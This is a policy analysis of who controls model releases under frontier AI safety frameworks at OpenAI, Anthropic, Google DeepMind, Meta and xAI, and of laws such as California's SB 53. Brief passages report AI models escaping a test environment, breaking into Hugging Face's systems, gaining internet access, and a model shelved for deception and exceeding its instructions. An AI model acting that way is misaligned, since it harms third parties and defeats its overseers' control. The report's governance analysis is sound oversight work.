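It isn't clear that the policy required the pause. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times had reported earlier that month that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If that part was the commitment to delay when Anthropic is in the lead, the new policy has already had more effect than its critics expected. But Anthropic's chief executive may regard the pause as a choice, because the essay in which he announced it, Amodei's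 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), has a section on the company's "voluntary actions". On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy. Under that version, unless a commitment to delay in Appendix A applies, the two executives can end the pause once they decide the risks are acceptable. They would need the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report only if marginal risk played a major role in the decision.

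## OpenAI's framework: advisory group, leadership and board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, responsible for "all final decisions", while an internal group advises and the board oversees. One person therefore makes the final decision on a release, whereas at Anthropic two executives share it. Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, appears still to be current, although OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

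In October 2025, OpenAI also made commitments to two state attorneys general that let a board committee halt a release. The framework predates these commitments and doesn't mention this power, so a grader who reads only the framework won't know everyone who can stop a launch.

### From test results to a decision

The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have such safeguards during development too.

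Before a launch, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each and how well they work. The group then recommends the launch, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards. Leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation.

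On paper, the group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This smaller power could be important because a model outside the framework skips the whole process.

The group isn't independent of the people it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted that the framework doesn't identify the members. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the group includes people whose own teams want the launch.

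### Deciding without the group

Under the framework, leadership can also make a decision without the group taking part, and the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This is one of the framework's better provisions, because an engineer could discover that leadership had launched a model against the group's advice. Bypassing the group is worse than rejecting its advice, because it may leave no recommendation for employees to request.

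Neither choice would violate the framework. Employees can report suspected violations, and OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for those it substantiates. Anthropic uses the same phrase. But a launch over the group's objections isn't a violation, so a compliance review would have to pass it.

Some reviewers have called on OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override the advisory group. The group's members will have studied the evidence closely, while the chief executive is under the most pressure to launch. If the chief executive can ignore their advice, they have influence only when the chief executive is already inclined to listen.

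The main argument for leaving one executive in charge is accountability. If a model causes serious harm, everyone knows whose decision it was, whereas executives and a committee with a veto could blame each other. The committee could also stall a launch by never finishing its review, which is presumably what OpenAI meant by a filibuster. Leadership may also have to act within hours, for example to withdraw a model whose safeguards have failed.

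These are good reasons to let one executive stop a release alone, but much weaker reasons to let that executive approve one alone. The framework already has a fast track for urgent reports. OpenAI could let leadership restrict or withdraw a model at any time but require the group's agreement to release one. The group would have a deadline to prevent stalling, and its decisions could be appealed to the board's committee. The chief executive would still be accountable for every release. Leadership would also have to give up control of appointments, because a chair chosen by the chief executive is unlikely to veto the chief executive's decisions.

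### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Under the framework's competitor clause, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions.

| Condition | Who could check it | Weakness |
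|---|---|---|
| The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | OpenAI, which makes the assessment | Easier to meet once a rival has raised the risk |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change | Anyone | No deadline |
| OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to validate this | Whoever receives the information | A low bar if the rival has almost no safeguards |

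The condition on overall risk becomes easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose Larkfield's filter stops its model from giving 50 people a year useful help with a weapon, regardless of what other models offer. If no other model offers such help, removing the filter raises the number of people who get it from zero to 50. If a rival's unprotected model already helps 1,000 people a year, removing the filter raises the total by at most 5 per cent, and Larkfield could argue that this isn't a meaningful increase.

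Public acknowledgement is the strongest condition because outsiders can check it and a company would find it embarrassing. However, the framework gives the board no special role in such a change, so the decision would presumably go from the advisory group to leadership as usual. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on a similar argument.

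Rivals can also influence a release without OpenAI using the competitor clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The clause's three conditions don't apply to this judgement, so the group could accept a weaker safeguard because a comparable model is already available, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce that it had lowered its requirements.

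### Blocking a launch and reversing one

Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The board "may reverse a decision" or require a different course of action.

The board can only reverse a decision that leadership has already made, so the power's usefulness depends on when the committee learns of the decision. The board can block a launch if the committee hears of it beforehand, but after the launch, the board can only order OpenAI to withdraw the model. Withdrawal would prevent further misuse, but it wouldn't undo an attack that a user had already carried out, and OpenAI couldn't recall weights it had published. Directors would also find it harder to withdraw a product that customers already relied on than to delay its release.

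The framework doesn't require leadership to notify the committee before a launch or to wait for an answer. Based on this text alone, the board has strong power to correct leadership's decisions, but whether it can block them is uncertain.

### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit kept control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring and secured commitments before letting it proceed.

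The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the Safety and Security Committee part of the nonprofit's board. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model's risks are within the thresholds for release and leadership has followed the framework.

The memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

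Delaware's terms are similar. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, according to the attorney general's statement, the committee can stop the release of a new product. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

If the committee must approve every launch, a model can't be released until it agrees, but if it can only halt launches, the release goes ahead unless its part-time directors notice a problem and act. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which launches, if any, need the committee's approval.

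The best evidence of how this works in practice is testimony that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring agreements, Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its "final review". He reported no pushback. The mention of a final review suggests that the committee examines at least some models before launch, which the framework doesn't require. It isn't publicly known which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether leadership wanted to launch them anyway.

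Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The directors may have to rely on information from the people they oversee, as Anthropic's trust largely did before April 2026.

In September 2026, Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, who didn't also sit on the company's board. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano, who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment seems to satisfy Delaware's requirement. California's slightly different wording requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone who was already a director in 2025.

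### The board that dismissed Altman

A board's legal power may be hard to use, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do, but most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The episode set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

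The nonprofit board formally had full control that month, including authority over the chief executive, but staff and investors had more influence over whether the decision would last.

The committee's power over a release should be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. A dismissal threatens the whole company, but few employees would resign over a three-week delay to a model. A director can also ask for a delay without accusing anyone of misconduct.

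A serious disagreement would still be difficult to resolve. If the company ignored an order to halt a launch, the nonprofit's board could remove the company's directors, but the two boards consist mostly of the same people. A critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony now provides a little evidence that it has, though the committee has met no resistance and so hasn't had to impose much.

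### Whether the agreements should change the grade

The memorandum with California is in some ways much more binding than the framework. Leadership can amend the framework after the advisory group has reviewed the change, but OpenAI can't terminate the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. Disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

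The protection is limited because the memorandum sets no penalty, and advance notice of a change doesn't include a right to refuse it. The agreement makes the existence of the committee's power enforceable, but the attorney general would have a much stronger case if OpenAI abolished that power than if the committee chose not to use it. The agreement therefore hardly affects whether directors use the power well.

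Whether the outside agreement should raise OpenAI's grade depends on what the grade is for. SaferAI scores only the text of a framework, so it should ignore the agreement. It gave OpenAI's board committee 90 per cent without counting the agreement, which leaves little room for a higher score. The GovAI rubric is meant to predict whether a company will keep its commitments, so a grader using it should count the agreement under oversight. The fairest approach is to grade the framework as written and record the agreement next to the grade.

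The framework should lose some credit for being out of date, though OpenAI could correct this with one sentence. An employee who reads it would learn that the board may reverse leadership's decisions, but not that the committee can halt a release even when the model's risks are within the thresholds.

Graders also have to decide which OpenAI document to score. In May 2026, the company published a second one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. According to Not For Private Gain, the new document omits the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The earlier document therefore describes the advisory process more clearly but is harder to enforce.

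### Decisions outside the release process

The framework's decision process is designed mainly for deployments, but some of OpenAI's most consequential decisions in 2026 were about testing and training. In July, the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

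The framework lets OpenAI select a model for review during development if it expects a severe risk. But it has no clear rule that a decision to keep a test running must go to the advisory group, let alone the board. A company could therefore follow this process at every launch without reviewing the decision that did the most damage. It isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes.

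For Critical models, the framework also commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI had no such standard and expected to update the framework before any model became that capable.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it paused some training and testing. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. Two days later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), apparently without a new version of the framework.

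OpenAI can argue that it kept its commitment because it paused some work and strengthened its safeguards, and the framework's text doesn't say where it must specify those safeguards. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising safeguards at the moment it needed them. The text doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI decides which safeguards would meet the Critical standard, so it also decides when the halt ends.

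The staff behind the process also changed. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The framework assigns decisions to the advisory group and leadership and doesn't name that team, so a grader who read only the text would not notice the change.

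### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). She said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

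In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it had held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Models must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

These accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company. They don't show whether the advisory group recommended it, Altman approved it or Kolter's committee asked for it. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. The rule behind the decision is also uncertain.

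| Possible basis | Who would have decided | Fit with the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient safeguards under the framework | Leadership, advised by the group | Plausible, since a deceptive model can undermine safeguards, but deception isn't a tracked category |
| A safety review between stages | Not public | Good, since these reviews include tests of the model's behaviour |
| The committee's power to halt a release | Safety and Security Committee | Possible, but nothing public points to it |
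| Leadership's own judgement | Chief executive or designee | Always possible |

The safety review seems the most likely basis for the decision. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already described an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. Version 2 of the framework doesn't mention this evaluation, so the rule that probably stopped the model isn't in the document that graders score. OpenAI may add this rule or a similar one. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify safety documentation for training runs.

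To check the decision, a grader would want four things that do not appear to be public: the pass mark for the alignment tests, the model's results, the advisory group's recommendation and the date the committee heard about the problem.

### What one blocked release can prove

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned launch for safety reasons. It is much weaker evidence about who has the power to block a launch, because either a cautious chief executive or an independent committee could have stopped the model.

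Suppose a grader starts with three equally likely descriptions of OpenAI: a cautious chief executive decides alone, an independent committee has a real veto, or the safety process is a formality. The grader thinks either of the first two kinds of company would shelve a model like this 60 per cent of the time, and the third kind 10 per cent of the time. After the decision to shelve the model, the probability that the process is a formality falls from 33 to about 8 per cent. The other two descriptions rise to 46 per cent each, so the decision doesn't help the grader distinguish between them.

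OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny when it made the announcement. It had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier, and had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, which probably limited the commercial cost. The same people might decide differently if a delay lasted a year and a rival was about to take the lead.

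Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The agreements with the attorneys general only partly address this objection, because the committee they protect still consists of OpenAI's own directors.

A launch that leadership wanted but someone else prevented would be much better evidence of blocking power. One of the two delays Kolter described may have been such a case. OpenAI could help graders by publishing when the committee requested each delay, its reasons, and what leadership had planned to do, leaving out sensitive technical details.

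## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: who decides and against what standard

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all updated their frameworks between April and June 2026, so SaferAI's scores for them are based on older versions. Meta now identifies the executives who approve a release, while Google DeepMind and xAI still don't.

| Newest text | Gap in the 2025 text | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | No named body approves a release | Remains |
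| | Company judges risk partly against rivals' models | Remains |
| Meta, 7 April 2026 | No named decision-makers | Closed |
| | Thresholds mainly cover threats a model would "uniquely enable" | Mostly closed |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | No named decision-maker | Remains |
| | Emergency steps that xAI "may" take | Mostly remains |

### Google DeepMind's councils

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, required the company to draw up a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, an early warning that it was nearing a dangerous capability (Google DeepMind, 2025). "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the plan. The framework gave three examples: the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

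Naming the councils was a limited commitment. They were only examples, so another body could have approved the plan, and that approval was an early step. The later decision to make a model generally available already belonged to an unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body", which had to find the safety case adequate.

The contents page of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, lists no governance section. After the framework replaced the councils' names with an "appropriate governance function", SaferAI gave Google DeepMind a lower mark for an advisory committee, which lowered its governance score by a little under 3 points. Without that reduction, its score would have been roughly level with Meta's.

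The lower mark doesn't show what changed inside the company. Google may have kept the councils, merged them and removed names that no longer applied, or given their decisions to an executive who wants the launch. The last would weaken oversight, but the new wording is consistent with all three. Approval records for one model released before the edit and one released after it would settle the question. Google could answer much of it by stating in each model card which body approved the release.

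Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) again includes a governance section, which is one paragraph long. The company calls its governance structure "well-established and comprehensive" and says it has clearly allocated responsibilities, but it doesn't name any body or office. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the update an improvement overall but called this section "thin". The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership.

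The review now covers more than it did under version 2.0, when it applied to general availability. Under version 3.1, when a model reaches one of the framework's capability levels, the unnamed function must find the remaining risk acceptable before external deployment. For risks from automated AI research and misalignment, it must also do so before high-risk internal use, such as having the model build security infrastructure. On paper, this is a firmer check than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice leadership can reject. But its value depends on whether the function is performed by an independent committee with the power to block a launch or by a product executive approving their own.

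Version 2.0 also mentioned that a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold if the available safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.1 omits this. It still bars deployment until the function accepts the risk, but this review doesn't apply to further development.

### Who approves a release at Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk first assign a model a risk level based on tests run without safeguards. That level determines which security measures Meta must put in place before it can consider deployment. Research and product teams then review the risk that remains with safeguards, and the two executives can ask for more tests, require stronger safeguards or approve the release.

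The framework is inconsistent about who gives final approval for a deployment. One passage lets either the Director or the Chief AI Officer approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The second passage probably prevails, because the Director works under the Chief AI Officer. Under either passage, a Director who thinks a model is unsafe can't stop the Chief AI Officer from releasing it.

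The Chief AI Officer also oversees all testing and mitigation, and is responsible for giving the Director enough staff, money and computing power. Meta says it uses a "Lines of Defense" model, but the executive who decides whether to accept a risk also supervises the person who assesses it. An internal governance function periodically reviews the company's risk practices, though the framework doesn't give it a say in releases.

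Meta's board "provides oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance", but the framework doesn't require it to approve releases or receive the risk assessments behind them. The two executives also confirm changes to the framework, so the people who must follow the rules can change them. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its policy.

Naming the two offices is still an improvement, because a regulator or journalist knows whom to ask about the decision if a release goes badly. That isn't true at Google DeepMind or xAI.

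### Threats that a model would "uniquely enable"

Under its 2025 framework, Meta mainly judged a model by whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat, meaning that the model would be an "essential controlling factor" in the outcome. This standard excludes many models that would make an attack much easier.

Suppose a small group would need two years to make a weapon without AI, three months with a rival's model and ten weeks with Larkfield's. Both models would cut two years to three months or less, but neither would count as uniquely enabling the attack, because the other would do almost as well. This kind of test becomes easier to pass as more companies release dangerous models.

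The new framework mostly replaces this test with whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat, which only requires the model to be a material factor. Both models in the example would probably meet that standard. The older phrase still applies in one of the two ways a model can reach Meta's highest risk level, but a model that would substantially contribute already needs safeguards at the level below.

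The way Meta measures a model's contribution could still bring back comparison with rivals. For several threats, the framework compares the model with what would be feasible without frontier AI, but its glossary describes experiments in which the control group can use existing AI models. If 10 per cent of people succeed at a task without AI, 50 per cent with existing models and 60 per cent with the new one, the new model adds 50 points compared with no AI but only 10 compared with existing models.

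The 2026 revision also changed what happens at the highest risk level. In version 1.1 of the old framework, Meta said it would "stop development" if it couldn't mitigate a critical risk. That level is now headed "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue development only with validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

The two rules could produce the same decision, since a risk that nobody can reduce should still prevent further work. But the new rule puts less emphasis on stopping and more on meeting the conditions for continuing, and Meta judges whether it has met them. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous". That is accurate for how the framework decides which threats count, but harder to accept for what it requires Meta to do when it finds one.

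### From "would" to "may" at xAI

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 described what the company would do if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm (xAI, 2025). The final version, published that August, made every step optional (xAI, 2025). The current version keeps most of that wording (xAI, 2026).

| Step | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify law enforcement | Would, immediately | May, if xAI decides it is warranted | Will send authorities the incident reports that the law requires |
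| Cut off accounts involved | Would | May | May |
| Shut the system down temporarily | Would | May | May |
| Review the event afterwards | Would | May | May |

The draft was less firm than the table suggests, because it described these steps as ones xAI would "potentially" take. But companies normally change "would" to "will" when they finalise a draft.

Companies need some discretion in an emergency, because a hasty shutdown over a false alarm could cut off hospitals or other customers. The draft already allowed for this, since xAI would shut a system down only if it determined that leaving it on would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. The August version also allowed xAI to reach that conclusion and still leave the system running without breaking its framework.

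Other changes in August made the framework more specific. The draft had only placeholders, such as "X%", for its safety thresholds. The August text set two numerical thresholds: a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. The second is lenient, but an outsider with access to the results could have checked whether a model met both.

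The 2026 version drops both numbers. xAI now promises to proceed only if it determines that a model's risks are acceptable, and it makes this determination a condition of public release. That partly answers the Future of Life Institute's complaint that nothing connected xAI's thresholds to its deployment decisions. But xAI doesn't say who makes the determination, and without a number, outsiders can't tell when a model should fail.

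The two-sentence governance section in xAI's new framework refers to "internal governance structures" and to legal and compliance reviews. The December 2025 version (xAI, 2025) made the people responsible for each risk also responsible for auditing whether the company followed the framework. The new text drops that arrangement, so independent checking is at least possible. It also drops the explicit promise that employees could report breaches anonymously and without retaliation, although it lists "employee escalation" as one way to learn about incidents.

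### Grok 4 and the missing model card

Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4 without a model card as an example of practice falling short of a framework. The launch was plainly less transparent than those of other leading developers, but the draft framework then in force makes it hard to show a breach.

The draft listed benchmark results, shared "upon new major releases", among the information that xAI "may publish". The results were for "relevant audiences", which could mean a few government officials. The draft also applied only to future models "not currently in development".

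In a data disclosure attached to its December 2025 framework, xAI reported that Grok 4 began training in about September 2024, five months before the draft. Every other model listed, except Grok 4.1, also began training before the draft. If development begins no later than training, the draft probably didn't apply to Grok 4 or any other model xAI released before the August version replaced it.

A reader of xAI's draft framework in February 2025 could reasonably have expected the company to publish safety results for its next major model. xAI published none at launch and could still argue that it had complied. Outsiders couldn't have checked that argument in July because xAI didn't disclose the training date until December. A grader who had read the draft closely would have given the promise little credit even before the launch.

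xAI also missed a simpler target. It planned to release an updated framework within three months of the draft, and took six.

### Standards set by rivals

Google DeepMind measures dangerous help with weapons or cyberattacks against a world without generative AI, so a rival's launch doesn't change its thresholds. Rivals' models matter later, when the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It considers whether similar models are already available with weaker safeguards, in which case another release may add little risk. The company may also treat its security as adequate if it matches that of comparable models.

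This reliance on rivals has grown. Version 3.0 made other developers' models a factor in reviewing a safety case, while version 2.0's review rules didn't mention them. Version 2.0 already let the company lower its recommended level of security if a model was no more capable than others widely available, but its example was models that hadn't demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Version 3.1 changes the example to public models with weaker security and drops the condition about harm.

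Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. The following example is invented, and its rule is looser than Google DeepMind's. Larkfield and two rivals, Brackwater and Osmond, each promise that a new model will be at most 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest competing model. They launch in turn, and each releases a model as risky as its promise allows. The figures are points of risk.

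| Round | Larkfield | Brackwater | Osmond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 36.4 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 16.1 | 17.7 | 48.5 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 64.5 |

Larkfield launches first and may exceed Osmond's 10 points by 10 per cent, reaching 11. Brackwater may then exceed Larkfield's score by 10 per cent, reaching 12.1, and Osmond follows with 13.3. After three rounds, the total has risen by a factor of about 2.7. The least risky model is now almost twice as risky as the riskiest one was at the start, although all three companies have kept their promises at every launch.

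The small allowance causes the continual rise. If each company could only match its riskiest rival, all three would end up at 10 points and stay there. That is still worse than the start, because the two more careful companies would have become as risky as the third. If each had to stay 10 per cent below its riskiest rival, the limit would fall each round, provided the riskiest company obeyed it too.

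A company could create such an allowance without writing one down. It might accept any increase in risk that it considers immaterial, and a series of immaterial increases can add up to a large one. Measurement errors could have the same effect. Developers know much less about their rivals' safeguards than about their own, and a company eager to launch may assume the worst about those safeguards. If each company overestimates the risk from its riskiest rival by 10 per cent and then matches that estimate, the figures are the same as in the table above.

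### The case against a fixed standard

Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. A company that keeps to a fixed standard may lose customers to the least careful developer and leave the total risk unchanged. Anthropic used a broader version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

Whether the argument holds depends largely on how many users would switch developers. Suppose two developers, Larkfield and Osmond, have a million users each, and their models carry 6 and 10 points of risk per million users, respectively. Larkfield can relax its safeguards, which raises its risk to 8 points but retains all its users, or keep them and lose some users to Osmond.

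- If Larkfield relaxes: 8 + 10 = 18 points
- If it holds and loses a quarter of its users: (0.75 × 6) + (1.25 × 10) = 17 points
- If it holds and loses half: (0.5 × 6) + (1.5 × 10) = 18 points

Holding the standard lowers the total unless at least half of Larkfield's users leave. Most companies would find it hard to estimate that share in advance, and the people who want the launch have a reason to estimate high.

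The calculation also covers only one round. If Larkfield relaxes, Osmond can point to Larkfield's new level when deciding on its own next model. A company that considers each launch separately will always miss this downside.

The argument works better for some risks than others. An attacker who can get the same help from another model may lose little when Larkfield refuses. But if Larkfield's model escapes its developers' control, it makes no difference that Osmond's model might have escaped too. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this, because it doesn't list rivals' safeguards as a factor when the company reviews deployments for risks from automated AI research or misalignment. It still allows comparison with rivals when judging security against those risks. The argument is weaker there, because thieves who steal a second powerful model may gain something the first didn't give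 them.

A framework could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum standard that applies regardless of what rivals do and allowing comparison with rivals only above it. It could also require the company to announce when it relies on such a comparison, as OpenAI must when it uses its competitor clause. Google DeepMind has no such duty, so outsiders may never learn that a rival's weak safeguards helped justify a release.

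### What comparing versions can establish

Comparing two versions of a framework can prove that a company changed its promise, and roughly when. Such comparisons prove that Google DeepMind removed the councils' names and that xAI gave itself permission not to shut down a dangerous system. This is some of the most reliable evidence available to a grader because anyone with both files can check it. It can also correct a company's description of an update, as with Meta's claim of greater rigour.

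The comparison is much weaker evidence of conduct, because a company can change its text without changing its practice, and vice versa. It also doesn't reveal motives. xAI could have written "may" because its lawyers wanted to avoid liability or because its engineers thought an automatic shutdown would be dangerous.

Without change logs that give reasons, outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment, as Stelling and colleagues point out. xAI's current framework has no change log. Google DeepMind's log lists what changed in version 3.1 without explaining why. It gives only dates for earlier versions, so it doesn't record that the framework stopped naming the councils.

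Meta's change log is the most informative of the three. It records the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", which a reader might otherwise have missed. But in the same document, Meta promises to publish a justification "as recorded in the change log" when it updates the framework. The log for the 2026 version describes the changes without giving reasons for them, so it falls short of that promise.

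A useful entry can be short. If Larkfield removed the names of two committees, it could write: "We merged these committees on 3 June. The new committee has the same members and can still refuse a release." A company could make its entry vague or lie in it, but the committee's members would know if the statement was false, and an auditor could check it against the committee's minutes.

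## Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Before 2026, a company that broke its safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which lets the state fine a large developer for not following its own published framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union's AI Act goes further by imposing duties that don't depend on what a company has promised.

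| Law | Status in December 2026 | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| EU, AI Act | Duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
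| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### What SB 53 requires

The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places most duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident involving a model could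 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics. One is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of the other processes. Another is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law sets no standard for either. A company doesn't have to name the person who decides, give anyone blocking power or promise to pause. Larkfield could cover the decision to deploy by writing that its chief executive reads the test results before every launch. xAI's two-sentence governance section may also be enough, since the law doesn't specify how much detail a description needs.

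A company can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This could correct some of the silent revisions that Zhu found, but the law sets no standard for the justification. Meta's change log for April contains no reasons, though the announcement of the new framework might count as a justification.

The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Penalizing a developer for breaking its own framework requires no proof of harm. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, but the law has no rule for counting violations. If a required safeguard is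 off for nine days, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or nine.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the same section gives no power to block a launch. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether rules centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk.

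The attorney general may also struggle to learn of a breach. Developers send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the state will publish yearly reports with anonymised, combined information on incidents and whistleblower complaints. Graders will therefore learn how many incidents and complaints were reported, but probably not which companies they concerned. The law does help investigators by requiring a company that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years.

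### Staff who report a breach

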